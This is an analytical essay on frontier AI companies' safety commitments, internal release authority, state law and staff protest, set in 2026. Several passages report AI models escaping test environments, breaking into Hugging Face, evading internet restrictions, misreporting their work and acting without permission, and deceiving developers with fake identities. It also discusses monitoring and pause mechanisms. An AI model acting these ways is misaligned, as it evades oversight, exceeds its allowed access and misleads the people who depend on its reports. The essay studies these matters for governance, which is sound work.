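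Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and it publishes reports on its progress. One goal was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for rewards by attacking them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Since April 2026, however, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

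Despite these additions, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, that accused the company of weakening its commitments, among other things. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors in a regulatory filing that it might be approaching its threshold for AI research. Eight days later, it wrote that they should treat the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). Anthropic's old policy would have made this harder to admit. At the end of the month, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Its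 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

These events fit Karnofsky's argument about the pressure to find models safe, since Anthropic announced that a model had crossed a threshold after crossing it no longer implied an automatic pause. But its models had also become much more capable, and that alone may explain the announcement. The delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. However, Anthropic chose to delay, and nobody outside the company could have required it.

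### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels and covered persuasion as well as weapons and cybersecurity. The April 2025 version kept only the top two levels and removed persuasion, which OpenAI planned to handle through its rules for users and for model behaviour. It also introduced the exception for dangerous releases by competitors. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company had cut back a promise to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) without including this in its list of changes.

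Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic did. Under its first framework, from May 2024, it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It reasoned that one company's precautions do little for society if a competitor's equally capable model has none.

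In revising their policies, companies have tended to list more risks and add procedures for managing them, while removing or qualifying promises that would have obliged them to stop regardless of what their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's monitoring has also been stricter since the summer of 2026.

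### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after several companies admitted that their models had broken out of test environments, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

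The companies agreed on four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

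The second layer would be the most useful to Hanna, the hypothetical tester, because the internal team would have a duty to get her shortened test fixed. But the team would still work for the company that set the launch date, so much would depend on whether it reported to the board committee or to the executives in charge of the launch.

The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord also names no supervising agency, no auditors and no standards for the auditors' tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

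After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future ones be precise, suit each company's line of business and let the public check the results. The accord requires "robust" controls without defining the word. It sets the same requirements for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies whose main business is AI models. It improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to the board and the companies did not promise to publish the findings.

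The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more hopeful. It argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies for breaking their promises because they had made them in public. The FTC enforces a ban on deceiving consumers, and since the late 1990s it has enforced this ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In Cato's view, the accord combines flexible rules with a real threat of enforcement.

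In such a case, the FTC would have to show that a company had misled customers about something that mattered to them. It would be much easier to prove that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls were not robust. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order and can seek fines only if the company later violates it. The agency would also have to be willing to act under a president who favours self-policing. Cato also questioned who would judge the controls, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen if a new developer never signed. It worried that vague rules could let the government punish companies arbitrarily.

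Two weeks after the signing, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They wrote that developers should first isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. His argument is a reason to doubt the more alarming interpretations of the incidents, but containment standards and incident registers are also meant to address engineering failures. Cato and the scientists disagree mainly about whether a company will keep a costly promise when the only threat is a lawsuit after the damage.

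A still looser set of promises followed on 4 December 2026, when the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III had hosted in September. They include requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always control it. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles are not intended to prescribe a system of regulation, and an auditor would have little to check until someone turns them into practice. The president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering said that this was up to engineers and meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

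### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises compulsory. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so releasing a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro without one could now break the law. The developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

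SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This ban may matter more to a tester than the duty to publish. If the company's public report described Hanna's four-day test as the full one, she could tell her manager that the report might be illegal as well as unfair to readers.

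New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, it will make Illinois the first American state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, in which auditors can report that a company ignored its own rules.

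None of these laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. A company that lowers its own threshold and explains why can comply by meeting the lower one. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, sees the lack of detailed rules as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know which tests to require. An independent board could change its standards faster than a legislature, which would partly answer Ball's objection. The state duties may not last, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal duty to publish or verify safety policies.

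### The antitrust limit on joint restraint

Most companies that have weakened their pause pledges say they would slow down if their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI support a pause only if several companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

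The leading case on safety as an excuse for limiting competition is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Courts judge many business agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, so a group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. The Court accepted that professional services may differ from other business and that ethical rules may sometimes promote competition.

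The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe applied these cases to AI in *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021). He noted that when competitors agree not to make a product, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Professions have no exemption, but courts have sometimes judged their standards under the more lenient rule of reason. Courts might therefore treat AI researchers more leniently than their employers, if they accepted that the researchers form a profession.

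The content of the code would still matter. A rule requiring members to report how long a test lasted restricts nobody's products and gives customers better information. A rule forbidding members to work on models above a certain capability would much more closely resemble the engineers' ban. Antitrust law therefore leaves much more room for a code that would help Hanna write an honest report than for one that would let researchers jointly refuse to build a model.

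On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

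The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may legally reach the same decision separately. Anthropic's delay in November was lawful if the company decided on it alone. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The legal risk is therefore no excuse for a company that neither acts alone nor supports regulation, but it does make a private pact among the companies a poor substitute for either.

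### The researcher who has to keep the promise

A published rule lets a tester object to a manager's decision without making the disagreement personal. If Hanna can cite a policy that requires three weeks, her manager has to explain why four days are enough. But if the company has already decided that other rules did not cover a coding model or an experimental release, her manager can say that this rule doesn't apply either. If the company rewrites the policy to drop the requirement, she can no longer cite it.

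A company's record also affects how much good Hanna can do by insisting on the full test. In the earlier invented example, fifteen days of testing had a 79 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability that the model had, and four days had a 34 percent chance. Suppose Hanna expects the company to act on such a finding 90 percent of the time. If she holds out for the full test, the chance that the company deals with the danger rises from 31 to 71 percent. If she expects it to act only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises from 7 to 16 percent. The risk to her career is the same in both cases, so testers have less reason to take that risk at a company that breaks its promises.

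Any employees who had told outsiders to hold Anthropic to its policy also lost some credibility when the company changed it, although they could not have prevented the change. Staff at such a company may be slower to vouch for its next promise and less willing to take risks to keep it.

A strict promise can also make a tester's job harder, because it brings the pressure Karnofsky described. Hanna might find it easier to report a dangerous ability under a weaker rule that required only disclosure, but the company could then release the model anyway.

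## Cases in which someone inside a company could stop a release

If Hanna's report described a dangerous ability, the release could still go ahead unless somebody with more authority stopped it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all assigned specific people or committees to review such decisions. Most of these reviewers work for the executives who want to launch. OpenAI has had the most public disputes over this authority, including one in which the board dismissed the chief executive and then had to take him back.

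### Who can block a release at three companies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety office | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council, and Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Who fills it | The company, at first from among its founders | The chief executive or a delegate | Google's own management |
| What it can block | A release, jointly with the chief executive | Nothing by itself, because it only recommends | General release of a model that has reached a danger threshold |
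| Who can overrule it | The board | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Google's senior executives |
| How staff report a breach | Internal reports, anonymous if they wish | A policy for raising concerns | Google's general reporting channels |

Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both co-founded the company. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has a larger stake in the company's success. The officer and the chief executive decide on releases together, so a disagreement between them would probably go to the board.

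OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, and the chair settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI's framework also gives employees an unusual right to ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Hanna could use this right to check whether the group had heard about her eleven missing days. The company also promises to track and investigate reported breaches, and to correct those it confirms.

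OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for its legal obligations, requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. The justification must cover foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A tester who later found such a condition could point to the company's own reasoning. But in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how often the group sees them.

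The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which dates to May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), has more independence. When OpenAI restructured its commercial arm in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee and OpenAI's nonprofit board. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial arm's board, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A day after joining, Christiano said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, a statement that an employee whose pay depended on the chief executive would find harder to make.

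Google DeepMind's councils consist of insiders. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired the other council. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of the danger thresholds in the company's framework, a suitable governance body must accept the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, after years of negotiation, Google had rejected a request from DeepMind's founders for a legal structure that would have given DeepMind more independence from Google.

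Reorganisations can make it unclear who is responsible for safety. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members into other teams. OpenAI disputed the report (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because a team can keep its name while its members move to new managers. A tester with a warning would still need to know which manager could delay a launch.

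### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, its duty was to OpenAI's mission, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest.

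Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 had soon signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days of dismissing Altman, OpenAI agreed to reinstate him. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

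The staff's threat to resign was the collective refusal that Davis hoped a professional code would produce, but they used it against the only people with the authority to restrain the chief executive. OpenAI could not operate without most of its employees, so their threat was far more powerful than one person's resignation. Microsoft's offer also meant that the staff risked little by making the threat, since anyone who resigned would have had another job.

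Staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. For example, an employee who held $2 million in shares and expected them to lose four-fifths of their value if Altman stayed away would have stood to lose $1.6 million.

It is harder to tell how much pressure came from colleagues. Employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider described strong pressure to sign and a reluctance to work for Microsoft. Another employee replied publicly that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning, which was too fast for peer pressure to be the explanation. Many staff may have thought the board was wrong. But once most colleagues had signed, the few who had not would have stood out if Altman returned.

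The board also gave employees little reason to take its side. Its statement cited no example of what Altman had concealed, and the directors did not explain themselves over the weekend. In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. According to Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal (2025), Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release without approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI, and OpenAI's independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

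Even so, the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board approved to investigate, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how staff would respond if a board blocked a dangerous model and published the test results, but much stronger evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may be useless if the staff would leave with him.

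AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first safety policy, and the advisory group it created, to 18 December 2023, a month after the crisis. The policy let the board reverse the leadership's release decisions. The board already had the greater power to replace the leadership, but when it used that power during the crisis, it could not keep the change in place.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

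A team can have a senior leader and a public promise of resources and still lack the means to do its work. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over the next four years.

In May 2024, after both leaders had left, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. According to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for specialised chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

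The promise was hard to enforce partly because people could interpret it differently. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, but the promise could also have meant 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the company then grew to 400 units, the team would receive 5 percent of the company's computing power under the first interpretation and 1.25 percent under the second. No public schedule set out how much the team would receive in any year, and nobody outside the leadership could order the company to provide it.

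Sutskever's position probably mattered as well. He was a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the team's leaders, and he had a seat on the board when the company made the promise. He lost the seat in November 2023 and largely stopped working at the office. Leike then had to compete for chips against teams whose projects brought in revenue. A chief executive can weaken a safety team this way without rejecting its findings, because a team short of chips cannot finish the experiments that would produce them.

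Outsiders could also check whether a company's safety teams get the computing power they were promised, if the company published the amounts promised and used each quarter. Under OpenAI's current framework, its leadership is responsible for providing the resources to carry out the policy, so the people who decide on releases also decide how much evidence the testers can gather.

### Hurried tests of GPT-4o

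OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Washington Post, the company squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper that they had "basically failed at the process".

An OpenAI employee who worked on preparedness gave the Post a different account. The employee said the team had completed the tests without cutting corners, though the work was intense and the company decided afterwards not to work that way again. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days and worked up to 20 hours a day. According to its sources, a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

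OpenAI's published assessment rated GPT-4o just inside the Medium level for persuasion, and the policy at the time allowed the release of models rated Medium. So the hurry does not seem to have led OpenAI to release a model that its policy prohibited. But the company could not have known this until the testers finished their analysis. If they had found a High rating after the launch, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using.

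The testers apparently coped by working longer hours. This hides the problem from people higher up, so a manager who sees a finished report has no reason to allow more time for the next one. Hanna could not have made up her eleven missing days even by working around the clock, and the policy did not give anyone in her position the right to move the launch date.

### When OpenAI stopped training in 2026

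The authority to stop a release cannot prevent damage that a model does during training. In July 2026, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) includes the chief scientist's explanation that monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Without monitoring, no alarm alerted the people who might have stopped the attack.

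OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for one kind of training on all models at or above the level of its Sol model. OpenAI said its largest run resumed only on 28 August, after meeting new security requirements. These decisions put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch the engineers ended up having to prove that launching was unsafe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, would extend this approach. It recommends that companies require structured safety documentation before any such training run on a frontier model continues. OpenAI describes complete safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. Its guidelines were a first attempt, so a tester could not yet rely on them as firm rules.

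In September, weeks after OpenAI introduced the new alarms, an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A junior employee who saw the alarm would not have had to persuade anyone that a vague worry was serious. Executives still had to accept the pause, but they had approved the procedure before they knew which project it would delay.

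OpenAI also paused while its main competitor kept going. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic had insisted, a few days before the August announcement, that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. The pause weakens the argument that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause alone, though it does not prove that a company can fall far behind without serious harm.

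### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and why

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without human help, but it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

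Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, and Mint's report attributes it to "the company". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, so most likely the testers reported the results, Jain's organisation advised against a release, and Altman or someone acting for him agreed. OpenAI has not described any vote by the advisory group or intervention by the board committee. The case therefore shows that safety staff could persuade the leadership, but not that they could have stopped a release that the leadership wanted.

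The standard for release is also only partly public. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. OpenAI did not publish a passing score or attribute the decision to one of its framework's danger thresholds. The model apparently failed a separate test of whether it behaved as people wanted.

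That test required weighing competing goals. Jain told reporters that a model trained to stay within its instructions can become lazy and give up when it meets an obstacle, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a product manager could reasonably have argued that customers would prefer it. Without a published limit, the safety staff could not have won that argument by citing a number.

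Comparing a model with its predecessor can also set too low a standard. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Refusing to release anything worse than the current model stops behaviour from getting worse, but doesn't fix the current model's faults.

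The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it often presents new products, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so it lost time and some sales rather than the whole investment. OpenAI was also under political pressure to be cautious that week. Its agents had been in the news for months, and the heads of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day.

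Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman three years earlier, called taking more time "a good decision" in the interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (WBOI, 2026). However, she doubted that companies in a race would judge risks as the public would want them to. Jackson (2026) also praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but objected that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. He pointed out that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, had strong incentives to release their models despite safety concerns. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

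A release decision also covers only part of the danger. Many of the known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never intended to sell. Jain said that the standard for models shipped to users was extremely high, and that development inside the company should be safe too. OpenAI has since added a check on a model's behaviour that can block its internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. For an agent that can attack other companies from inside a laboratory, that check may matter more than the final approval for release.

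### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic has tried to prevent its investors from overruling its safety decisions. According to its filing to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described in October 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

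Suppose the Responsible Scaling Officer wants to delay a model and the chief executive does not. The trust could help because it elects most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, and its trustees would not lose money on their own shares if the launch slipped. It can also ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. But the trust can help only if it learns about the dispute in time. If the launch is four days away, the power to choose directors at the next election will not be much use, and the officer will need a current director who responds quickly.

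The founders could protect the officer by outvoting outside shareholders who wanted to replace a cautious management with one that would launch sooner. But their vote does not protect the officer from the founders themselves. An officer who is also a founder has some influence over how the founders vote, while an officer hired later from outside would have none.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing control. This should reduce the influence of money on their judgment. If a founder had shares worth $10 billion and a launch raised the price by 5 percent, the founder would gain $500 million. After giving away 80 percent, the gain would be $100 million. That is still a lot of money, and founders may care about winning the race for other reasons.

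Neither arrangement is permanent. The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend the arrangement. Under the version Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees might therefore hesitate to use their power if doing so would unite shareholders against them.

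The trust has not yet faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would support it. A stock market listing could make them more willing, because employees who can sell shares regularly depend less on a single deal. It could also make them less willing, because they would see the share price fall within minutes of news of a conflict. Directors would have a better chance of blocking a launch if they had already told staff what evidence would lead them to do it.

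### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing offers a longer record of what happens when employees have to delay their own company's product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it gives some employees on Boeing's payroll the legal authority to approve designs and tests on its behalf.

The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the US House of Representatives then investigated how the aircraft had won approval.

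The committee's 2020 report cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not show how often such pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. These employees had a formal duty to a regulator and a channel for complaints, which is more than most AI testers have, but many still perceived pressure or worried about reporting it.

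In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, four employees with delegated authority knew about the test, and none told the FAA. The rules did not clearly require them to. An AI company has a similar gap in its rules if staff must report a model's final score but not odd results during testing.

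Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people companies choose, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Boeing also changed its management structure. In 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that these changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

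A government could give AI testers a similar legal role, so that Hanna's signature counted as the regulator's. Her manager would then break the law by pressing her to sign and, if she refused, would have to explain the refusal to an official as well as to colleagues. Boeing's experience suggests that she would also need someone outside the launch team to set her pay. The rules would have to state which findings she must pass on, and the regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand those findings.

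### What made authority hold

No safety office in the AI cases publicly stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. OpenAI's testers succeeded with GPT-6.1 Astra when the leadership agreed with them, but they had much less success over the timetable for GPT-4o. The Superalignment team could not obtain chips that the leadership preferred to use elsewhere. The leadership's support therefore looks like the most important condition for success, which is worrying because a safety policy matters most when the chief executive wants to ignore it.

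Good evidence can win colleagues' support for stopping a release. Before the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, testers found specific faults that customers would have noticed. OpenAI's board had much more power in 2023 but gave staff no comparable evidence. A safety officer who can show colleagues a failed test may achieve more than a board that asks them to trust its judgment.

Making a pause the default response to a problem also helps. OpenAI's alarms trigger a pause unless staff can quickly establish that they are false, so nobody needs the courage to interrupt an expensive run. The September incident suggests that this can work, although OpenAI designed the alarms, described the results and had strong reason that month to look careful. A harder test would be whether an alarm stopped a profitable launch when the company had less reason to look careful.

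Independence from the launch team seems necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not depend on Altman for their income, but they lost because the company depended on people who did not support them. Boeing's representatives had the regulator's authority, but Boeing paid them. The internal teams and board committees that the White House accord requires could have either weakness. People with the authority to stop a release would need secure positions, direct access to the test results and a regulator to call if the company ignored them.

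### Refusals that nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often internal authority works, because the public hears mostly about the failures. If a tester asks for another week and gets it, the launch is delayed, and customers may never have known the original date. The tester has no reason to call a journalist, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. The company may prefer to attribute the delay to ordinary engineering. Even a manager who changed their mind because of the tester's warning may later remember having been cautious all along.

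The public record could make objections seem less successful than they are. Suppose that testers at a hypothetical company object to 20 launches, and the company gives way 12 times and overrules them eight times. If 5 percent of the successful objections and half the failed ones become public, outsiders will hear of 0.6 successes and four failures on average. They would conclude that objections succeed 13 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

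Companies sometimes have a reason to publicise a success, as OpenAI did in September 2026. This only partly corrects the record, because they will tend to choose cases in which management looks responsible. They are less likely to describe a launch that executives wanted until a junior tester refused to sign. Board committees can be equally discreet. Zico Kolter, who chaired OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but would not say whether it had ever done so.

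OpenAI already promises to document the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Each year it could publish how many releases the group advised against, how many testers asked for more time, and what happened in each case, without revealing anything about the models. An auditor could check the published information against the internal records. Hanna would then know how often her company had listened to earlier objections before she decided whether to object herself.

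## Cases in which staff protested, resigned or organised

AI researchers who cannot change a decision inside their company can still protest in public or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman called protest "voice" and leaving "exit", and argued that each affects the other. Managers take a protest more seriously if they know the protesters could leave. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to protest. Loyalty can keep them in the organisation long enough to try to change it.

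Hirschman also observed that leaving does not always free people from an organisation's mistakes. Officials who resign over a war, for example, still live in the country fighting it. Researchers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are in a similar position, since it would harm them wherever they worked. That gives them a reason to stay and argue, or to explain publicly why they are leaving.

### Earlier protests at Google and OpenAI

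In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract end in 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protesters kept Google out of such work for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. Maven has reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

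Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive apologised for the doubts her departure had caused among staff, but the company did not reinstate her.

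In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused and expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

That June, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "A Right to Warn". They argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They asked employers to give up non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism, and to let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since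 published their whistleblowing policies, but these mainly cover internal reports.

### Petitions in 2026

Staff petitions against military work had little effect in 2026. In March, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. More than 600 employees opposed Google's agreement to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, but Google went ahead. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind developer said management had ignored two earlier petitions, each with hundreds of signatures.

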